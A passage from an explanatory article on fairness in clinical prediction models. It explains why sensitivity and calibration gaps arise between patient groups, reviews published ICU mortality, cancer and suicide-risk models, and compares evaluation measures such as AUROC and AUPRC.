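| Patients at 5% risk, none flagged | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Events among them | 450 | 490 |
| Event rate | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | about 11% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Specificity | 92.4% | 98.5% |

The model misses 60% of the events in group A and 89% of those in group B, although nothing went wrong in training. Its predictions are correct, and training it on more patients of the same kind would not change them. Most of group B's events happen to people whose records indicate a low risk. The model could identify more of these events only if it had new predictors that distinguished some of these people from others with similar records.

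The event rates in this example are only two percentage points apart, but the sensitivities differ almost fourfold because sensitivity depends on how risk is spread within each group. A third group in which everyone had a risk of 7.5% would have the same event rate as group A, and the model would flag none of its events. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and argues that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

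*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of cases. It considers several ways in which groups can differ. Even a model that predicts risk as accurately as the available predictors allow was not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of these cases.

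The example above shows what they call covariate shift. Patients with the same record have the same risk in both groups, but the groups have different mixes of records, so adding group membership to the model would not improve its predictions. Under outcome shift, patients with the same record have different risks depending on their group, and adding group membership improved the predictions in their simulations.

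This argument shows only that a gap can arise without a training failure. A gap in a real model may still come from too few events or a poor fit. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues warn that even comparing patients with similar records may not separate these causes.

### Calibration and equal error rates

The measures in the table constrain one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects them. If p is a group's event rate and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, then:

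false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

For group A, this formula gives a false positive rate of (0.075 / 0.925) × (0.7 / 0.3) × 0.40, or 7.6%, and for group B it gives 1.5%. If two groups have equal precision and equal sensitivity but different event rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or detects no events. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its high-risk label was about equally precise for Black and white defendants, but 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable.

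Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on any threshold. They asked for three things at once: calibration within each group, the same average predicted risk in both groups among people with the event, and the same average in both groups among people without it. The core of the argument is short. Let y be the average predicted risk among people with the event and x the average among people without it. In a calibrated group the predicted risks add up to the number of events, so:

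p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when x = 0 and y = 1. The model must then give a risk of 1 to everyone who has the event and 0 to everyone else. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal event rates. Allowing small violations doesn't help much, because a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the event rates are nearly equal. Equal event rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it, as the invented third group shows.

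Paulus and Kent describe a clinical test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its precision is 50% in a group with an event rate of 20% and about 63% in a group with an event rate of 30%, so a positive result is more likely to be correct in the second group. In their example, keeping precision at 50% in both groups would raise the second group's false positive rate from 20% to about 39%.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) resolves part of the conflict by showing that a tool can keep calibrated scores and still have equal error rates if its developers choose the yes-or-no classifications separately from the scores. But this can add many false alarms. To raise sensitivity in group B from 11% to 40%, the clinic would have to flag another 3,200 patients, all with a risk of 5%, and precision in that group would fall from 30% to about 6.5%. At a threshold of 20%, the clinic accepts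 four false alarms for each event it catches, but there would be 19 for each event among these extra patients.

Whether equal error rates justify this trade-off depends on the decision. Paulus and Kent argue that such fairness criteria matter when patients compete for scarce resources, such as an organ or a place in a care programme, or when a flag leads to something coercive. If a prediction helps a patient weigh the benefits and harms of a treatment, they argue, the patient needs an accurate risk estimate. A suicide prevention team that can call only a few patients a day is rationing its help, so by their reasoning unequal sensitivity would be a fairness concern even if the model were correct.

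### Why rebalancing cannot repair a label

Rebalancing changes how much each training record counts, but it does not change the recorded outcomes. Suppose a group has 5,000 patients who see a doctor regularly and 5,000 who seldom do, and 250 patients in each half have the event, so the true risk is 5% in both. If clinicians record 240 of the events among the regular attenders but only 60 among the others, the model learns risks of 4.8% and 1.2%.

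A developer who knew that 200 of the 500 events were missing might give each recorded event extra weight, so that the 300 recorded events counted as 500. The predicted risks would then rise to about 7.8% and 2.0%. The average would be close to the truth, but the predictions would be too high for regular attenders and still too low for the others, because the extra weight goes mainly to the kind of patient whose events clinicians already record, and the 200 missed events remain in the data as non-events. SMOTE, which interpolates between recorded events, would have the same weakness.

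Checking performance by group would not expose the problem if the test set had the same gaps in recording. Among people who seldom see a doctor, the original model would appear perfectly calibrated, with 1.2% predicted and 1.2% recorded. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues note that nobody can detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. That knowledge has to come from outside the data set, such as from a review of patient charts or a study of how officials certify deaths.

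Another method gives more weight to tested patients who were unlikely to get a test, which can in principle correct for unequal testing. As Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues point out, it works best when the records contain everything that influenced both testing and the outcome, which is hard to guarantee. Training only on tested patients avoids false negatives among the untested, but it may discard most of the data and produce a model that doesn't apply to untested patients.

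Paulus and Kent recommend choosing a better label. They describe an algorithm that used future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and a label closer to medical need corrected this. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* describes models that predict the results of screening for postpartum depression rather than diagnoses, because clinicians are more likely to miss the diagnosis in women from racial and ethnic minorities. The models missed a smaller share of positive screens among minority women than among white women. This approach depends on routine screening, because labels would again be missing for any group that a clinic screened less often.

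## How large are the gaps in models that have been tested?

In tested models, the gap in sensitivity between patient groups ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. The widest gaps are in models that predict suicide death, where some groups have only a few dozen recorded deaths. Suicide attempts are far more common, and models that predict them mostly have smaller gaps. In models that predict hospital death, the group with the worst predictions differs between data sets. Except where noted, developers trained the models below on all patients together, without resampling or reweighting.

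### Deaths in intensive care

Afrose and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death using 14,681 intensive care stays from the MIMIC-III benchmark, 13.5% of which ended in death. They did not give it patients' race or age. Before trying any correction, they tested it with one threshold for all patients. Its sensitivity was 0.61 overall, 0.50 for Black patients and 0.83 for Hispanic patients. Across age groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.51 in patients aged 90 or over to 0.72. Precision was 0.40 overall and similar in most groups, but it was 0.09 for patients under 30.

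These figures are averages over three training runs, without confidence intervals. Repeated runs show how much the results vary with chance during training, but not how much they depend on which patients are in the test set. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, studied the same benchmark, which keeps about 15% of its patients for testing. Their group sizes and death rates imply about 30 deaths among Black patients and seven or eight among Hispanic patients in the test set. With so few deaths, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from roughly 0.33 to 0.67 for Black patients and from 0.48 to 0.96 for Hispanic patients. Both ranges include the overall value of 0.61.

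The low precision for patients under 30 is probably due more to their low event rate than to the model. In the whole benchmark, 5.6% of their stays ended in death, compared with 13.2% of all stays. If the network had the same sensitivity and specificity for young patients as for everyone (0.61 and 0.88), its precision for them would be about 0.23. It would be 0.09 if their event rate were 2%, which would mean two or three deaths among the roughly 130 young patients in the test set.

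Afrose and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each group. This changed sensitivity and precision by less than 0.1 in the larger groups and made performance worse in smaller ones, such as patients under 30. They suggest that the validation set had too few of these patients to choose a threshold that would work for new patients.

A second model, which predicted deterioration in the same intensive care data, had a sensitivity of 0.40 for Black patients and 0.39 for patients aged 90 or over. Both models use patients from the same hospital, so the low value for Black patients does not independently confirm the first result.

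### One benchmark, two thresholds

Röösli and colleagues found a much lower sensitivity for the benchmark's own model, also a neural network, which identified only 25.5% of the deaths (95% confidence interval 21.1% to 29.9%). The two networks ranked patients equally well, and the difference in sensitivity comes almost entirely from the threshold, although Röösli and colleagues describe the low sensitivity as a class imbalance problem.

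| | Afrose and colleagues | Röösli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tuned on the validation set | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 97.9% |
| Precision | 40% | 62% |
| Flags per 1,000 stays | about 180 | about 48 |
| Missed deaths per 1,000 stays | about 45 | about 86 |

The last two rows apply each network's sensitivity and specificity to the test set's event rate of 11.6%.

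Röösli and colleagues kept the benchmark's original threshold of 0.5. Afrose and colleagues first recalibrated the predicted risks. They then found the three thresholds with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, and chose the one with the best average of sensitivity and specificity. When risks are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it would be about 0.24 here. At their threshold, the model caught more than twice as many deaths as at 0.5 but raised about six times as many false alarms.

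Röösli and colleagues compared patient groups by AUROC and AUPRC, neither of which depends on a threshold. Both were lower for Black patients than for white patients. They were also lower for patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) than for privately insured patients, although the two groups had almost the same death rate in the test set (8.5% and 8.3%). Neither measure differed notably between men and women.

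They then ran the model, unchanged, on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford, of which 10.2% ended in death. The AUROC fell to 0.827 (0.810 to 0.843) and the sensitivity to 18.6% (15.6% to 21.6%). Performance was again much worse for Black patients than for white patients, based on about 33 deaths of Black patients. The gap between patients with Medicaid and those with private insurance disappeared. When the researchers retrained the model on Stanford data, the insurance gap returned and the gap between Black and white patients widened. But the retrained model had a much smaller test set. If it held 15% of the stays, as in the original benchmark, it contained about four deaths of Black patients.

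Röösli and colleagues think the low number of Black patients may explain part of the gap. They also point out that Asian and Hispanic patients had no such pronounced disadvantage. These groups are even smaller in MIMIC-III, at 2.4% and 3.1% of patients, compared with 8.2% for Black patients.

The groups ranked differently on calibration. In MIMIC-III the model predicted an average risk of 10.4%, but 11.6% of stays ended in death. It clearly understated risk for patients on Medicare, the public programme that covers most people over 65, and slightly overstated it for Medicaid patients. At Stanford it predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but the observed rate was 10.2%, and it understated women's risk more than men's. After retraining, the average prediction was closest to the observed rate for Black patients, the group in which the model was worst at ranking patients by risk.

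### Deaths on all wards at Stanford

Pfohl and colleagues' pooled model predicts deaths on all wards (event rate about 2.1%) and had an overall AUROC of 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.83). They compared groups without setting a threshold, so their results don't show how many deaths a clinic would miss. The numbers of deaths below are estimates based on each group's size and death rate, and on the test set containing 25% of patients.

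| Group | AUROC (95% interval) | Deaths in test set |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) | about 170 |
| Black | 0.82 (0.77–0.87) | about 40 |
| Hispanic | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) | about 170 |
| Other race or ethnicity | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) | about 180 |
| White | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) | about 560 |
| Women | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) | about 490 |
| Men | 0.78 (0.77–0.86) | about 630 |
| Aged 18 to 30 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | about 40 |
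| Aged 30 to 45 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | about 70 |
| Aged 45 to 55 | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) | about 130 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | about 240 |
| Aged 65 to 75 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) | about 280 |
| Aged 75 to 90 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | about 360 |

The AUROC varied little by race and ethnicity and was lowest for white patients, the largest group. By contrast, the intensive care model at the same institution did much worse for Black patients. The two models differ in their patients and predictors. The contrast could also be partly chance, because each result for Black patients depends on only 30 to 40 deaths.

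Differences by sex and age were larger. The upper limit of 0.86 for men is probably a misprint, since more men than women died and the men's interval should be about as narrow as the women's. Maternity patients may explain some of the difference between the sexes and some of the high AUROC at ages 30 to 45. They rarely die in hospital, and a model can use their records to give them a lower predicted risk than almost everyone else.

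The AUROC was 0.73 in both the youngest and oldest groups. A shortage of deaths can't explain the pattern by age, because the oldest group had the most deaths of any age band. Many older patients have long histories of serious illness, which probably makes it harder to predict from past records who will die during a particular stay.

A shortage of deaths may matter more for calibration. Pfohl and colleagues measured the average difference between the predicted risk and the observed death rate among patients given the same prediction. It was 0.27 percentage points overall, 0.65 for Black patients (0.43 to 1.1), 0.63 for patients aged 18 to 30 (0.53 to 0.76) and 0.68 for those aged 75 to 90 (0.35 to 1.0). The errors for the three groups are similar in size, but they are about a sixth of the death rate for the oldest patients, about a third for Black patients and almost as large as the death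 rate (0.69%) for the youngest.

### Deaths after a cancer diagnosis

Afrose and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. They used data from 199,000 patients in the SEER registry, 12.7% of whom died within that time. The network's sensitivity was 0.67 overall. Among racial and ethnic groups, it was highest for Black patients (0.74) and lowest for Hispanic patients (0.61). Precision was between 0.53 and 0.58 in all of these groups.

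The gap by age was wider. The network predicted 58% of the deaths among patients aged 40 to 50 and 91% among those aged 90 or over. Nearly 60% of the oldest patients died within five years, so a threshold chosen for the whole population flagged a large share of this group, including half of the survivors.

In lung cancer, five-year survival is the rarer outcome, so the researchers predicted survival. The pattern by age reversed, and the network identified every survivor under 30 but missed 40% of survivors aged 80 to 90 and 70% of those aged 90 or over. In both cancers, sensitivity was higher in the age groups where the event was more common. A single threshold would be expected to produce this pattern even if the predicted risks were correct.

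Men and patients under 30 each make up 0.6% of the breast cancer training data. The network performed about as well for men as for women, but poorly for patients under 30.

### Deaths by suicide

*Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest gaps. The study covered 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven US health systems. Within 90 days of a visit, 768 patients died by suicide, and 3,143 visits (2.2 per 10,000) were followed by a suicide in that time. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with LASSO to the visits of a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half. The predictors included race and ethnicity, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire.

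The event counts and rates in the table cover both halves of the data. The AUROCs without an interval come from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

| Group | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 (0.815–0.840) |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 (0.598–0.681) |
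| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 (0.513–0.686) |

With a threshold at the 90th percentile of predicted risk, the model flagged 62.2% of the visits followed by suicide among white patients (95% confidence interval 59.2% to 65.0%), 27.5% among patients whose race or ethnicity was not recorded (21.0% to 34.7%) and 10.0% among Black patients (0% to 23.0%). Flagging a tenth of all visits at random would also catch 10% on average. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reports that, at the stricter 95th percentile, the model identified nearly half of suicides among white patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

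Coley and colleagues also trained a random forest, which they had expected to be more accurate across groups, but it was not. Its sensitivity at the 90th percentile was 52.8% for white patients and 6.7% for Black patients, and its AUROC for American Indian or Alaska Native patients was still only 0.642 (0.579 to 0.710).

The results for Black patients depend on very few people. About half of the 65 visits would be in the test data, and the sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% match three and two flagged visits out of 30. The whole study had about four such visits for each person who died, and at that ratio the 30 visits would belong to seven or eight people. The American Indian or Alaska Native group would have about ten visits in the test data, from two or three people.

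The problem also seems to differ between Black patients and American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.775, so the model ranked them by risk only somewhat less well than it ranked white patients. Their recorded suicide rate per visit was about a fifth of the white rate, so even a correct model would show part of the gap in sensitivity. The recorded rate may be too low, however, because of misclassified suicides. A low recorded rate doesn't explain the gap for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, whose rate was close to the white rate. The model ranked them by risk little better than chance.

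The low AUROC for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity is the hardest to explain by a shortage of events. This group had 313 visits followed by suicide, more than the Asian group's 187, but its AUROC was almost 0.2 lower. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's Council on Minority Mental Health and Health Disparities, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients have so little contact with care that nobody records the information. If so, their records would also contain few of the diagnoses and prescriptions that the model uses, and adding more such patients to the data would not help much.

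### Suicide models with smaller gaps

Kaiser Permanente did not use Coley and colleagues' models in its clinics. Its clinical models predict suicide attempts, and an audit of the one used in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. The institute's announcement gives no figures for this audit, so it is unclear how large a gap it could have detected.

In *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023) tested a model that predicts suicide attempts at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. The data covered 1,408,682 mental health visits by 254,777 patients, and an attempt followed within 90 days of 9,093 visits (0.65%). The AUROC was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.85) and varied little across racial and ethnic groups. These details are from Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide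 attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023).

Sensitivity varied much more. At 95% specificity, it ranged from 28% (22% to 36%) for American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 48% (35% to 60%) for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. At 99% specificity, it ranged from 7% (4% to 10%) for patients with other or unreported race and ethnicity to 38% (26% to 51%) for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. American Indian or Alaska Native patients, for whom sensitivity was lowest at 95% specificity, had the highest attempt rate of any group, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits. The gaps are smaller than those for suicide deaths, but the headline's claim that the model performs well across groups is true mainly of the AUROC.

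*Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models do not generally fail to predict suicide deaths in small groups. The study used 2,069,170 emergency visits with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis, again from seven health systems. Suicide followed 899 of these visits within 90 days (4.3 per 10,000). The AUROC was 0.823 (0.810 to 0.836), and the 5% of visits with the highest scores included 34.8% (31.1% to 38.7%) of those followed by suicide. Simon and colleagues report similar performance across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

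However, this study had fewer visits followed by suicide than Coley and colleagues' study. If Black patients accounted for the same share of these visits as in the outpatient data, they would have had about 19. A test with so few events could miss a large gap, so a finding of "similar" performance is weaker evidence for small groups than for white patients or for men and women.

Models that predict suicide attempts can also perform unequally across patient groups. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* reports on models that predicted attempts over 18 months among patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The largest cohort had 1,210,222 outpatients. The models performed consistently better for men than for women, but results by race alone were mixed. Among outpatients, the AUROC was higher for white than for Hispanic patients,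 while in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. When the researchers combined race and gender, the outpatient model performed better on every measure for white men than for white or Hispanic women.

The difference between men and women also depends on the health system. Shortreed and colleagues found the opposite result, with their best overall model of suicide attempts after mental health specialty visits reaching an AUROC of 0.865 (0.862 to 0.867) for women and 0.843 (0.839 to 0.847) for men.

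### Existing models in new populations

In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024), Haroz, Rebman and colleagues tested whether published models work for a group that had contributed little to their training. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and used records from an Indian Health Service unit in the south-western United States. Of the 16,835 adults in the data, 324 attempted suicide and 37 died by suicide. The main analysis covered about 331,600 visits, of which about 0.3% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. In this analysis, 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native.

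Two of the models, both logistic regressions with LASSO for primary care, came from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley and colleagues' study. One predicted suicide attempts, with an AUROC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.85), and the other predicted suicide deaths, with an AUROC of 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92). A random forest from Vanderbilt University did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) for attempts and 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) for deaths. The 10% of visits scored highest by the network's model included 51.2% of the visits that were followed by an attempt, compared with 19.6% for Vanderbilt's model. Both needed recalibration before their predicted risks matched the observed rates.

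American Indian or Alaska Native patients made only 1.1% of the primary care visits in the network's validation data. A model can therefore rank patients well in a group that contributed few of its training events, if its predictors work similarly in that group. Haroz and colleagues suggest that the network's model transferred better because it used fewer predictors, chosen for their known links to suicide, while Vanderbilt's relied more on counts of billing codes.

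The AUROC of 0.86 for deaths is hard to compare with the 0.599 that Coley and colleagues found for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Coley and colleagues included only mental health visits, while Haroz and colleagues included visits of many kinds, and a model can easily rank patients with no mental health problems below those with serious ones. Both results also depend on few deaths. At the Indian Health Service unit, only 18 people who died had a visit in the preceding 90 days at which staff could have intervened.

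The network's suicide attempt models did not transfer as well to UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* covers 755,322 visits there, of which 1,141 (0.15%) were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. The AUROC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health clinics, compared with about 0.84 and 0.85 for similar models in the network's own systems. At the thresholds used, sensitivity was 25% in primary care and 3% in mental health clinics. Most patients were white, so poor transfer is not limited to minority groups.

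The UMass researchers also trained the new models whose sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero. Neither test set had more than 12 visits by Black patients that preceded an attempt. Many of these models gave extra weight to events to correct for class imbalance. The researchers split the data by visit, not by patient, so visits by one person could appear in both the training and test sets. This may have inflated the results in mental health clinics, where the AUROC reached 0.98.

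### What separates attempts from deaths

Shortreed and colleagues predicted both outcomes in the same seven health systems, so the difference in event numbers is easy to see. The table shows the estimated number of events in their test data for mental health specialty visits, calculated from each group's size and event rates. The estimates for deaths account for the slightly smaller number of visits in that analysis.

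| Group | Visits followed by an attempt | Visits followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | about 18,700 | about 650 |
| Hispanic | about 6,900 | about 140 |
| Black | about 2,100 | about 7 |
| Asian | about 1,350 | about 45 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | about 350 | about 6 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | about 300 | about 7 |

For predicting suicide attempts, the simplest model had an AUROC between 0.830 and 0.861 in every group with a known race or ethnicity. The best model for American Indian or Alaska Native patients reached 0.844 (0.823 to 0.864). Shortreed and colleagues had too few suicide deaths to calculate confidence intervals for three of the six groups.

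Small numbers also make the event rates unstable. Shortreed and colleagues report a suicide rate of 0.002% of visits by Black patients in their test data, while Coley and colleagues found 0.0056% in almost the same set of visits. The two studies classified race slightly differently, but most of the difference could be due to whether a handful of people were placed in the test data or the training data.

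Attempt models have many more events in every group and smaller gaps, as we would expect if a shortage of events caused the gaps. A shortage could harm the death models by leaving them too few events to learn from and by making their test results erratic. But the outcomes also differ in ways other than the number of events.

*Comparing Risk Prediction for Suicide Attempts and Deaths After Emergency Department Visits* (2026) covers 872,627 emergency department episodes among 511,559 patients with mental health disorders. Within 180 days there were 4,525 nonfatal attempts and 434 suicide deaths. The model for attempts had an AUROC of 0.874, and the model for deaths had an AUROC of 0.787. When the researchers used the attempt model to predict deaths, its AUROC was only 0.724, although it was trained on ten times as many events as the death model. The two models shared 73% of their 15 most important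 predictors, but those predictors evidently relate differently to the two outcomes.

Suicide attempts and suicide deaths also differ in how they are distributed across patient groups. In Shortreed and colleagues' data, women had more attempts per mental health specialty visit than men (0.71% and 0.55%), but men had more than twice the rate of suicide death (0.036% and 0.015%). The attempt rate for Black patients was 73% of the rate for white patients, but in Coley and colleagues' data, the recorded suicide rate for Black patients was 21% of the rate for white patients. With one threshold for everyone, a model predicting deaths would therefore tend to flag fewer Black patients relative to white patients than a model predicting attempts would, even if both had unlimited training data. Researchers could separate this effect from the shortage of events by randomly discarding attempts until each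 group had as many attempts as deaths, then retraining the attempt model and comparing the gaps.

Shortreed and colleagues also took the labels from different sources, using health records for nonfatal attempts and state death records for suicide deaths. A death enters the state's records whether or not the person had been seeing a doctor, but a nonfatal attempt enters the health record only if the person gets care and a clinician codes it as self-harm. People who avoid care have fewer recorded attempts and fewer recorded predictors. If such people are more common in one group, a model that predicts attempts could look as accurate for that group as for others because many of the attempts it would have missed are absent from the test data.

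## Which measures show a gap, and which hide it?

A model can have the same AUROC, sensitivity and specificity in two patient groups and still do more harm than good in one of them. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, with 100 events in A and 20 in B. Patients fall into a high, medium or low tier based on their records. In both groups, the high tier contains 50% of the events and 5% of the non-events, the medium tier 30% and 15%, and the low tier 20% and 80%.

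| Tier | Group A: events / patients | Group A: true risk | Group B: events / patients | Group B: true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 / 95 | 52.6% | 10 / 59 | 16.9% |
| Medium | 30 / 165 | 18.2% | 6 / 153 | 3.9% |
| Low | 20 / 740 | 2.7% | 4 / 788 | 0.5% |

A group-aware model assigns every patient the true risk in the table. A group-blind model has no information on group membership, so it assigns each tier its average risk across both groups: 39.0%, 11.3% and 1.6%. The clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. With the group-blind model, it flags the high and medium tiers in both groups. With the group-aware model, it flags the same two tiers in group A but only the high tier in group B.

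| Measure | Group-aware: A | Group-aware: B | Group-blind: A | Group-blind: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 10.0% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 94.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 31% | 17% | 31% | 7.5% |
| Average log loss | 0.236 | 0.077 | 0.245 | 0.093 |
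| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 60.0 | 4.6 | 60.0 | −5.8 |

The group-blind model shows no gap between the groups in accuracy, AUROC, sensitivity or specificity. But its risk estimates for group B are more than twice the true risk, and its net benefit in group B is negative, so group B would be better off if the clinic flagged nobody. The group-aware model estimates every risk correctly, yet its sensitivity differs by 30 percentage points between the groups. These results assume that the recorded events are correct.

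### Accuracy, sensitivity and precision

Accuracy depends mostly on the event rate. Flagging nobody would be 90% accurate in group A and 98% accurate in group B, which is better than either model. A gap in accuracy between groups with different event rates is therefore weak evidence about the model.

Sensitivity has a different weakness, because a model with the wrong risks can score better on it, on average, than a model with the correct risks. In group B of the example, the model with the wrong risks has a sensitivity of 80% and the model with the correct risks has 50%. A measure that doesn't allow this is called "proper". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and assessed whether each was proper.

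Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The model underestimated their risk. When the researchers corrected this, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy, F1 and most other measures based on correct and incorrect classifications got worse. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the researchers' criteria. It is improper, and it mixes statistical performance with clinical value because it ignores true negatives.

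Paulus and Kent's example showed that precision depends on the event rate even when error rates are equal. The group-blind model's flags are right 31% of the time in group A and 7.5% in group B. Staff who respond to the flags and the patients they call would notice that difference. Sensitivity and precision are both worth reporting for each group, provided they are measured at the threshold the clinic would use.

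### Is AUROC deceptive?

Afrose and colleagues call AUROC and accuracy "deceptive" for imbalanced data. They argue that both measures mostly reflect how well a model performs on the many patients without the event, so they can stay high even when the model misses many deaths. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for classifying rare cases, also warns that common cases may dominate the AUROC.

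Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. Class imbalance does make accuracy misleading, but AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the event and one without, so both outcomes get equal weight however many non-events there are. When sensitivity is low but AUROC is high, the threshold is often the reason. The two MIMIC-III networks, for example, ranked patients equally well but differed widely in sensitivity because of their thresholds.

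AUROC is a sound measure of ranking, but the critics have a point that people can read too much into it. Clinics also need to know how many flags will be false alarms. The best model that Shortreed and colleagues built for suicide attempts after mental health specialty visits had an AUROC of 0.858. When they flagged roughly the top 1% of visits, sensitivity was 18.2% and precision was 11.1%. That is eight false alarms for every correct flag, which a clinician could not have predicted from the AUROC. When an event is rare, small changes in specificity also matter a great deal. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the false alarms but raises the AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

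AUROC also cannot detect miscalibration in one patient group, and an AUROC calculated within a group covers only pairs of patients from that group. In the example, the group-aware model's AUROC is 0.83 in each group but 0.87 for all 2,000 patients together. The overall figure is higher because it includes pairs from different groups, and the model can rank many of these correctly from group membership alone because group A has more events.

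This helps to explain why Pfohl and colleagues found a lower AUROC for both the youngest and the oldest patients at Stanford than for the whole cohort. Across all ages, ranking an 80-year-old who dies above a 25-year-old who survives raises a model's AUROC. Within one age band, age helps much less in ranking patients. A group's lower AUROC therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the model treats that group worse than others.

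Ranking across groups matters when patients compete for the same places. In the example, the group-aware model ranks a group A patient with the event above a group B patient without it 96% of the time, but it ranks a group B patient with the event above a group A patient without it 64% of the time. If a care team could call only the patients with the highest scores, the events it missed would be in group B. The within-group AUROCs, both 0.83, would not show this.

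### AUPRC and the event rate

Many researchers who distrust AUROC use AUPRC instead. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the score of each patient with the event. Random scores give an AUPRC of about the event rate, but an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the event rate.

AUPRC is therefore a poor measure of the gap between groups with different event rates. Both models in the example rank patients equally well in groups A and B, but the AUPRC is 0.38 in A and 0.11 in B. For this reason, Afrose and colleagues avoid using AUPRC to compare data sets with different event rates. But *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, uses the largest difference in AUPRC between groups as its measure of fairness. If a disease is more common in one group, that difference could be large even for a model that ranks patients equally well in every group.

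One proposed remedy, the precision-recall-gain curve, rescales precision and sensitivity to account for the event rate. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for measuring performance by group, includes it but warns that the area under the curve is often undefined when samples are small and events are rare, which is when someone would most want to use it.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, raise a further objection, which concerns the use of AUPRC to choose between models. Their Theorem 1 writes the two measures in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the event, FPR(t) the share of patients without the event who score above t, and E the average over all such t. Then:

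AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(no event) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

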